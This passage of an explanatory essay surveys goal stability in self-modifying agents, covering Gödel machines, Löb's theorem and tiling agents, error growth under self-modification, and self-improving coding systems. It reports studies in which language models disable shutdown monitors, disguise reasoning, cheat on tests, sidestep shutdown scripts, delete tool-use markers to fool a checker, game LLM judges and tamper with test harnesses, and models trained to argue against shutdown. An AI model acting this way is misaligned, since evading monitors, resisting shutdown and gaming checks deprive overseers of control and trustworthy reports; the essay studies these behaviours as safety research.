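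Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to write code that passed a set of tests, which they could do only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it detected them planning to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about 90% of the time, which is consistent with a goal that changes only how the agent responds to correction.

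None of the set-ups simply told the models to leave the monitor alone, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the transformation. A plain instruction can be enough for some models. Thorstad reports an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading models sidestepped a shutdown script in 88–95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

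## Can an agent prove that a rewritten version of itself is safe?

The theorem on realistic agents assumes that the agent knows what every modification would do. An agent could find out by proving what a modification would do before making it. This works for some rewrites, but a theorem of logic is an obstacle when the new version will also act on proofs.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The program starts with three parts. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, interacts with the environment. A set of axioms describes the hardware, the starting program, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which accounts for computing time. A proof searcher uses these axioms to look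 for a rewrite and a proof that it is worth making.

The machine carries out a rewrite at time $t$ only if it has proved that

$$u(\text{switch at } t) > u(\text{don't switch at } t)$$

where $u$ is the expected total reward over the rest of its life. Not switching means that the current program continues, including its search for other rewrites, so the machine has to compare the rewrite with everything it might find later.

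For example, suppose the machine has a million steps left and earns 0.6 per step. A rewrite would raise this to 0.7 but delete the proof searcher, so switching is worth 700,000. If the searcher would need another 1,000 steps to find a rewrite that earns 0.8, waiting is worth 600 + 999,000 × 0.8 = 799,800. The inequality is then false, so a machine with true axioms can't prove it. Schmidhuber calls every rewrite that passes the test "globally optimal", meaning that switching now is better than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

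Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true, because a consistent description of the wrong environment could justify a harmful rewrite. The machine must also ignore every improvement whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. But engineers often adopt changes without proof because the changes did well in tests.

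Finding the first proof may take far too long. The initial searcher runs many proof-writing programs and gives each a share of the time equal to its prior probability. If the right program is 20 instructions long and there are 10 possible instructions, its share is $10^{-20}$, so the search can take about $10^{20}$ times as long as running that program alone. The machine could later replace its searcher with a faster one, but it has to use the original searcher to find the proof for that rewrite.

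The paper presents a design and theorems, not a working machine. The self-rewriting programs that engineers have built since then test their changes instead of proving that they help. In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers simulated a related idea. Within a given family of agents, an agent's loss in an environment is how far it falls short of the family's best score there. The "Gödel agent" is the one with the smallest worst-case loss. They drew 100,000 random agents of each size and tested them in 500 random environments. Larger agents achieved a smaller worst-case loss, with diminishing gains. These agents didn't search for proofs, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave open how Gödel agents relate to Gödel machines.

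### Löb's theorem

A rewritten Gödel machine may contain a proof searcher that will make further rewrites. The decision to switch then depends on whether that searcher's theorems will be true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

Write $\Box\varphi$ for "the system proves $\varphi$". Löb's theorem holds for any consistent or inconsistent system that can express ordinary arithmetic and check its own proofs. If the system proves "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true", it also proves $\varphi$:

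$$\Box(\Box\varphi \to \varphi) \to \Box\varphi$$

So the system can prove that its proofs of a statement are sound only if it can already prove that statement. The derivation in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) runs roughly as follows. Assume the system proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$.

1. Construct a sentence $\psi$ that means "if this sentence is provable, then $\varphi$".
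2. Suppose $\psi$ is provable. The system can check that proof, so it also proves that $\psi$ is provable. From these two facts it can prove $\varphi$. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$.
3. Combining this with the assumption, the system proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.
4. That is exactly what $\psi$ means, so the system has proved $\psi$.
5. It can check that it has done so, which gives $\Box\psi$, and step 3 then gives $\varphi$.

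Now let $\varphi$ be the false statement 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this also proves 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why an agent rejects its own copy

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn. They called such agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward design fails because of Löb's theorem, and named this problem the Löbian obstacle.

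*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) illustrates the problem with a program that can be asked whether it would like some chocolate, or given another program's source code and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designer wants the program and all its later successors to take the chocolate. A program is called good if every chain of accepted successors that starts with it contains only programs that take the chocolate.

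1. The program acts only on what its formal system $T$ proves, so it accepts a successor only if $T$ proves that the successor is good.
2. Someone offers it an exact copy of itself. The copy takes the chocolate and will accept any program $Z$ that $T$ proves to be good.
3. To prove that the copy is good, $T$ therefore has to prove that whenever it proves some $Z$ to be good, $Z$ really is good.
4. Let $Z$ be a program that refuses chocolate, so that $T$ can prove $Z$ is not good. The claim in step 3 then implies that $T$ never proves the opposite, so $T$ would have proved its own consistency.

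If $T$ is consistent, the program must reject its own copy. But if everything $T$ proves is true, the copy is good, and anyone who trusts $T$ can conclude this.

The program could check any single proof that the copy showed it. The difficulty, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), is having to approve in advance every judgement the successor might make. If the successor is more capable than the agent, the agent can't avoid this by predicting the successor's decisions and checking them one by one. Someone who could predict every move of a strong chess program could play as well as it does. Reasoning about a successor whose choices one can't predict is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adopts the principle that a tiling theorem must allow for such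 successors.

The obstacle makes even some simple rewrites of a Gödel machine harder to justify. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But if the searcher's theorems could be false, a faster searcher might reach a harmful rewrite sooner. The machine can't prove in general that its theorems are true, so it seems to need another way to rule this out.

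### A chain of weaker systems

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the axiom that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. A chocolate program that uses $T_3$ can accept one that uses $T_2$, because $T_3$ has the axiom about $T_2$. That program can accept one that uses $T_1$, which can accept one that uses $T_0$. The last program has no such axiom about any of these systems, so the chain ends after three rewrites.

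Starting at a higher level only delays the point at which the agent runs out of levels, because the levels are whole numbers and each rewrite lowers the level by at least one. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent's future self is part of its environment, so an agent may need to approve its successor even when it merely keeps running. An agent that started at level one million and had to approve a successor every second would run out of levels in under 12 days. It would also be able to prove less and less, although self-improvement is usually meant to make an agent more capable.

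### Ways to approve a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that technical constructions can avoid the obstacle, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. One construction, Benja Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", uses the same system in every generation. The system contains a symbol $K$ for an unspecified whole number. An axiom lets the system trust its own proofs with $K$ lowered by one, so if it proves a statement about $K$, and $K$ is greater than zero, the statement holds for $K-1$.

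A program is good for $K$ rewrites if it takes the chocolate and so do its successors over the next $K$ rewrites. Each program accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor is good for $K$ rewrites. A copy of the first program takes the chocolate now. The copy has a proof that any program it accepts is good for $K$ rewrites, and the axiom turns this proof into a guarantee for $K-1$. The copy is therefore good for $K$ rewrites, so the first program can accept it. But the first program never proves that the chain of successors will take the chocolate forever. The method works better for goals that an agent can split into finite stretches than for goals about the whole future.

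*Working through a small tiling result* weakens the requirement by redefining a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that $T$ *proves* to be good in the same sense. The claim in step 3 above becomes "if $T$ proves that $Z$ is good, then $T$ proves that $Z$ is good", which is trivially true. The program can now accept its copy, and it still accepts every successor that the original design would have accepted.

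However, the program has shown only that each later successor will come with a proof. To conclude that these successors will take the chocolate, someone has to trust $T$, and the program can't establish that trust itself. The essay also calls the method brittle. For example, the program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a safety proof exists, because accepting it would require the program to trust $T$ again.

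A third approach is to restrict the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting it prove theorems but not act, so that the first agent decides what to do with each theorem. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean barring changes to some parts of its code. Such a machine cannot hand control to an improved version of itself.

Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other. Suppose two programs that can read each other's code play the prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would make them both cooperate. The programs' shared proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both cooperate, and they do. Ahrenbach describes work by Andrew Critch that extends this result to programs with limits on the length of their proofs. The theorem is useful here because mutual cooperation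 depends on what the programs can prove, whereas in the chocolate example, proving that a successor is good doesn't make it good.

### Changing the logic

The derivation of Löb's theorem uses the fact that a system can check its own proofs. In logics of knowledge and belief, the corresponding principle is positive introspection, which means that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach shows that several standard logics break down if they include this principle and allow self-referential sentences. In S5, the most common logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every statement, including false ones.

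Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection, so an agent may believe that a successor is safe without believing that it believes this. In both logics, agents never believe contradictions, and they believe something only if they consider it possible that they know it. An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a system like $T$ can't give up positive introspection, because checking a proof is a calculation that can be done in arithmetic.

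These logics would also lead to a contradiction without positive introspection, because they would still have the rule that whatever an agent knows is true. Consider the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know it, which makes the sentence true. But this reasoning proves the sentence within the logic, and under another rule the agent knows everything the logic proves, so the agent does know it. Deriving this contradiction, known as the paradox of the knower, doesn't require positive introspection. Ahrenbach's rules for belief avoid it because beliefs may be false, but Ahrenbach doesn't show that an agent with these beliefs would approve a successor.

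### Trust in probabilities

According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. That year, Paul Christiano and co-authors proposed a way for an agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Take the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the agent knew it gave the sentence a probability of 0.4, it would know that the sentence was true and should raise the probability to 1. If it knew it gave 0.6, it would know that the sentence was false and should lower the probability to 0. Under the proposal, the agent gives the sentence a probability of 0.5 but is uncertain whether that probability is exactly 0.5 or very slightly lower. In general, the agent can know its own probabilities to any desired precision but not exactly. No feasible computer could run such an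 agent.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and co-authors introduced logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them as computation proceeds. It is computable but far too slow for practical use. Each probability works like the price of a bet that pays \$1 if the statement is true. The prices must not let any trader with an efficient strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

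This requirement leads to a form of self-trust. In cases where the inductor's future self will give a statement a probability of 0.9, its present probability for that statement also approaches 0.9 over time. If it stayed at 0.7, a trader could buy at 0.7 in those cases and sell at 0.9 later. The inductor can therefore defer to a version of itself that has run longer, without knowing what probabilities that version will assign.

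The guarantee holds only in the long run. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't had time to make them coherent. An agent could also trust its future self's beliefs without trusting its decisions, so logical induction alone doesn't give a tiling theorem.

### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

An agent can have reasons to rewrite itself that are unrelated to Löb's theorem. In "counterfactual mugging", a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for \$10. On tails, it gives the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = \$45 on average. Causal and evidential agents refuse to pay once they have seen heads, so before the toss they would prefer to rewrite themselves as agents that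 pay.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this reason. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything, so it pays without needing a rewrite. Demski and colleagues study two versions. The first chooses a whole policy at once. If outcomes depend only on how the agent behaves, it can choose the behaviour that a rewrite would produce, so it never strictly prefers the rewrite. This proof is simple but doesn't involve Vingean reflection, because the agent settles all its later choices in advance.

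The second version chooses one response at a time, so its responses can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent has to press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets \$10 for two greens, \$5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press is red with probability above 2/3, it presses red, and it may end up with \$5 instead of \$10. A tiling theorem has to assume that problems like this don't arise.

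With that assumption and several others, Demski and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{rewrite}] \le \max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a]$$

where $a$ ranges over the actions that don't modify the agent. Imagine a robot that could solder its circuits to force itself to take a certain action later. It would do equally well by only pretending to solder and then choosing that action anyway. Choosing the best action later would be at least as good. The robot knows the rule by which it makes decisions, so it expects to choose the best action and gains nothing from the soldering iron. It doesn't need to know which action that will be.

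The theorem covers only rewrites that change a single response and don't force further rewrites. It also assumes that the agent values its later choice at least as highly as it would if it had already worked out the best action. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it "almost a violation" of their Vingean principle. They present their results as mathematical sketches.

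A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, lets the agent misjudge the value of its later choice by up to $\varepsilon$. The agent may then prefer a rewrite, but by at most $\varepsilon$. One version of the result assumes that the agent keeps trying every combination of its actions, though less and less often, and that each combination has a stable average reward. Under these assumptions, the agent's average preference for rewriting falls to zero. The agent can learn this without rewriting itself, by pretending to modify itself and then taking the action that the rewrite would have forced.

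An average error that approaches zero does not rule out serious mistakes. An agent could make one at rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on and still have such an average, but a single bad rewrite could be permanent. Trying every combination of actions is also dangerous in a world with traps.

### Is the obstacle an artefact of proof?

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI owes its recent success to a shift from logic to statistical learning. Agents based on proof also have to assume a prior distribution over environments, so they remain uncertain about the world even with proofs. Today's language models act without first proving theorems about their actions. An agent that accepts 99.9% confidence that its successor is safe doesn't need the general guarantee that Löb's theorem rules out.

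Such an agent still needs a reason to be 99.9% sure. If each rewrite independently had a 99.9999% chance of being safe, a million rewrites in a row would have only about a 37% chance of all being safe. A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* proposed shrinking the permitted risk with each rewrite. For example, risks of 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on add up to less than 1%, however long the chain. The essay's author replied that the agent would need a reason to trust the probability distribution that produced these figures. Tests can give evidence about situations like those tested, but a more capable successor may face or create different ones.

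The strict impossibility therefore comes partly from requiring proof, but the agent's trust still has to be justified when that requirement is dropped. Demski and colleagues' theorem doesn't require the agent to prove anything before it acts. In place of a proof, it assumes that the agent correctly values its own later choices.

Demski and colleagues also apply the idea of tiling to people deciding whether to trust an AI system. The Löbian obstacle is less of a problem for these people, because they can use stronger axioms than the system they are checking, as the program with $T_3$ did when it accepted the one with $T_2$. They still have to judge a system whose decisions they may be unable to predict.

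## Does goal stability survive errors and limited computation?

A perfectly rational agent that foresees the effects of rewriting itself will keep acting by its original goal. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) gave small imperfections to the agent in Everitt and colleagues' model of self-modification. They proved that the damage from one kind of imperfection can grow exponentially as the agent rewrites itself, while the damage from three other kinds stays within a fixed limit.

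### Four imperfections

Utility again lies between 0 and 1 at each step, so an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ can earn at most 10 in total. The agent may have any of these faults:

1. It makes suboptimal choices, each worth at most $\varepsilon$ less than the best one.
2. Its utility function gives scores that are wrong by up to $\varepsilon$.
3. Its model of the environment is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ about the probability of any set of next percepts.
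4. Its discount factor $\gamma$ is lower than the correct one, $\gamma^*$.

Tětek and colleagues measure the damage at step $t$ as the utility the agent stands to lose from then on, with no discount on step $t$. In the table, $k$ is the number of steps at which $\gamma^k = 1/2$, about 6.6 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Fault | Greatest loss at step $t$ | Example with $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choices | $\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$: 0.1 at step 1, 10 from step 45 |
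| Wrong utility function | $\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$: 0.2 |
| Wrong model | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$: 1.65 |
| Wrong discount factor | about $\frac{2(\gamma^*)^k - 1}{1-\gamma^*}$ | $\gamma^* = 0.99$: 87 out of 100 |

Only the first bound depends on $t$, but the others can still be large. Suppose one job pays 1 at each of the next seven steps and then nothing, and another pays nothing for seven steps and then 1 at every step forever. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ values them at 5.2 and 4.8, so it takes the first. With the correct discount factor of 0.99, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2.

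These losses don't grow, because the agent still optimises perfectly by its own standard. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function rejects any successor that would do worse by that function, so its hundredth version scores as well on it as its first. The gap between its function and the correct one stays the same. The same argument applies to a wrong model or discount factor.

### How a small error grows

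The proof for suboptimal choices uses an agent that behaves well for a while and then stops. Suppose a cleaner earns 1 at each step if it cleans and 0 if it idles. Its policies form a numbered series, and each one installs the next. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, policies 1 to 44 clean and all the later ones idle. At step 1, the cleaner's loss is only $10 \times 0.9^{44}$, or 0.097, which is within the permitted error. The loss looks larger as the idle period approaches:

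| Step | Utility lost from this step on | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.1 |
| 23 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 34 | 3.14 | 3.24 |
| 45 | 10 | 10 |

Discounting reduces a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1. The first policy may lose up to $\varepsilon$, measured at step 1, so $\delta$ can be as large as $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$.

Self-modification matters because the error limit applies only to the first policy. If someone restored policy 1 at step 40, it would restart the series and the cleaner would clean for another 44 steps. An agent that couldn't modify itself would have to meet the limit at every step with the same policy. Policy 45 doesn't meet the limit, and the model doesn't require it to.

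Greater accuracy delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. With an error of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the cleaner could still idle from step 89. Making the cleaner more patient delays the failure more. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the original error of 0.1, it would have to clean until step 688.

### Could the agent protect itself?

The cleaner uses up its whole margin of error in the most damaging way possible. Tětek and colleagues study this case to find out what a designer could guarantee, and they don't predict that real agents will behave this way. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any step and that nobody corrects it. They also put a strict limit on the size of errors, whereas a more realistic model might have mostly small errors and a few large ones.

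Whether the result is worrying also depends on why the agent discounts. A designer who really cared that little about step 45 would have lost only 0.097. But designers may discount because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and still want a clean floor next year. Tětek and colleagues leave open the case of a fixed number of steps without discounting. The problem should be milder there, because a point lost at step 45 would count as a full point at step 1.

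Tětek and colleagues point out that knowing about its errors wouldn't necessarily make an agent more careful, because its reasoning about them would be subject to the same margin of error. Refusing irreversible changes wouldn't help the cleaner either, because each of its rewrites is reversible. Any later version could reinstall policy 1, but the idle versions don't do so.

A safeguard outside the agent's control would work better. Tětek and colleagues prove that restoring the first policy never loses more than $\varepsilon$ of utility and may gain far more. A timer that restored it every 20 steps would keep the cleaner from reaching policy 45, but it would also erase any real improvements. The utility function could also penalise self-modification, an option they say needs more research. If the penalty were 0.2 per rewrite, an agent whose choices were always within 0.1 of the best could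 never make a rewrite that brought no benefit. It would also have to forgo useful rewrites that gained less than the penalty.

### Systems that test their own rewrites

In place of the Gödel machine's proofs, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, use tests. They start with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The system then repeats a loop:

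1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new version on programming tasks.
4. It adds the version to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

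After 80 rounds, the best version of the agent solved 50% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included a tool for editing part of a file and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. They also helped when the researchers switched the language model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

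The archive protects the system from bad rewrites, as the timer protects the cleaner. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each version could build only on the latest one, a poor rewrite made later progress harder. The tests are also noisy, because the system tried most versions on no more than 60 tasks. With 60 tasks, chance alone typically moves a score of 50% by about six points.

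In a side experiment, the same system had to stop its language model from pretending to use tools. The agent's code wrote markers whenever it really used a tool, and the researchers' checker counted any markers in the model's own text as faking. One version got a perfect score after two rewrites by deleting the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The model still faked tool use, but the checker could no longer detect it. Like the delusion box, this rewrite changed the evidence without changing what the evidence was supposed to show. Such cases were more common when the agents could see the checker's code.

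### What stays fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a stable goal because its agents can't rewrite the benchmark that scores them. They don't have to want to keep it. Later systems have moved more of the process inside the loop:

- The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by the success of all their descendants, since a version's own score is a poor guide to how its offspring will do.
- Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let the system rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. It matched the earlier system's gains on Polyglot and also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots.
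- Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², which rewrites an agent that does AI research.
- Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluators evolve too.

| System | What it can rewrite | What plays the role of the fixed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tools, instructions and workflow | Programming tests |
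| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure for proposing changes | Tests for each type of task |
| AIDE² | The research agent's search method, memory and instructions | Scores on data hidden from that agent |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agents and their evaluators | Test results and human judgements used to score the evaluators |

In all four, the language models' weights also stay fixed during the search.

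AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites in eight days. Its score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that engineers had developed over two years. Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, here meaning code that ran faster in an isolated test but not in real use. Reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% of 38 test cases, though nobody had selected for this. One accepted version repaired a faulty scoring script. But noise can make a bad rewrite look good, and the system then builds on it. It is also unclear whether the gains compound. In a comparison with only three runs of each, an improved agent was no better at running the rewriting process than the engineers' agent.

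The Red Queen system shows how a fixed reference can stop errors from accumulating. At scheduled points, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the fixed reference data. If every estimated score is within $\eta$ of the true one, the winner is at most $2\eta$ worse than the best candidate. So as long as the first evaluator stays among the candidates, no later evaluator is more than $2\eta$ worse than the first, however many replacements occur. The cleaner had no such reference, because each policy chose its own successor.

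Even when a measure is fixed, optimisation can raise the score without improving what the measure was meant to track. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that filled an agent's explanations with keywords that the judge scored highly. The score rose, but the agent got no better at finding defects. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) found the same pattern in agents that were improving other programs. Of their optimisations of graphics-chip code, 73.8% raised the visible score without any gain on the real tasks.

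Later versions of an agent can also inherit bad edits. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, had a language model search the published records of several systems for edits that compromised testing, record-keeping or other safeguards. It flagged 63% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds, and some early edits survived into the final best agent. These figures are rough, because in a trial with planted edits the auditor missed a quarter of the bad ones and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If it flagged ordinary edits that often, it would raise at least one false alarm in about half of all rounds with ten edits.

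### Do trained models protect their goals?

The agents in the theorems keep their goals because they consult a utility function whenever they consider rewriting themselves. A trained neural network need not contain one. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs score well. This produces a policy, while the function that calculated the scores remains in the training software.

Two cleaners can behave identically in training but choose actions differently. One predicts how clean the floor will be after each action and picks the best. The other has only learned to suck when it senses dirt and to move on when it doesn't. If someone offers them a rewrite that would make them idle, the first predicts a dirty floor and refuses. The second has no rule for such offers, so its response depends on how its training happens to generalise. A utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the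 second cleaner does would fit either response, so we can't use it to predict which will occur.

Language models are even harder to describe this way, because the same weights can pursue different goals under different instructions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions they receive before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt and could test and revise it until it decided to stop. Across 54 runs, all six models kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity, even in a run with more than 100 revisions. The two Claude models always chose to stop, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs.

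This is weak evidence of goal preservation. Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. The weights never changed, so the values may have recurred because the same network generated every version. Nobody tried to give the models different values, so whether they would resist such a change was not tested.

Experiments in which models get around a shutdown script are closer to a test of goal stability, but a model may do that just to finish its task. Training can also produce self-preservation directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trains models to argue against being shut down or replaced, on the grounds that they would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. A model could give those reasons without caring whether its goals change.

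*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) uses a design that separates these possibilities. In each scenario, a maintainer proposes to permanently end one of five things: the model's exact weights, its conversation history and memory, the archive of its earlier versions, its long-term objective or its stable preferences. Everything else stays the same, including how well the model does its tasks. The theorems about goal preservation predict resistance only when the change threatens the objective, or preferences that are part of it. However, the experimenters first train each model to identify with one of the five, so the design tests only what training can make a model protect.
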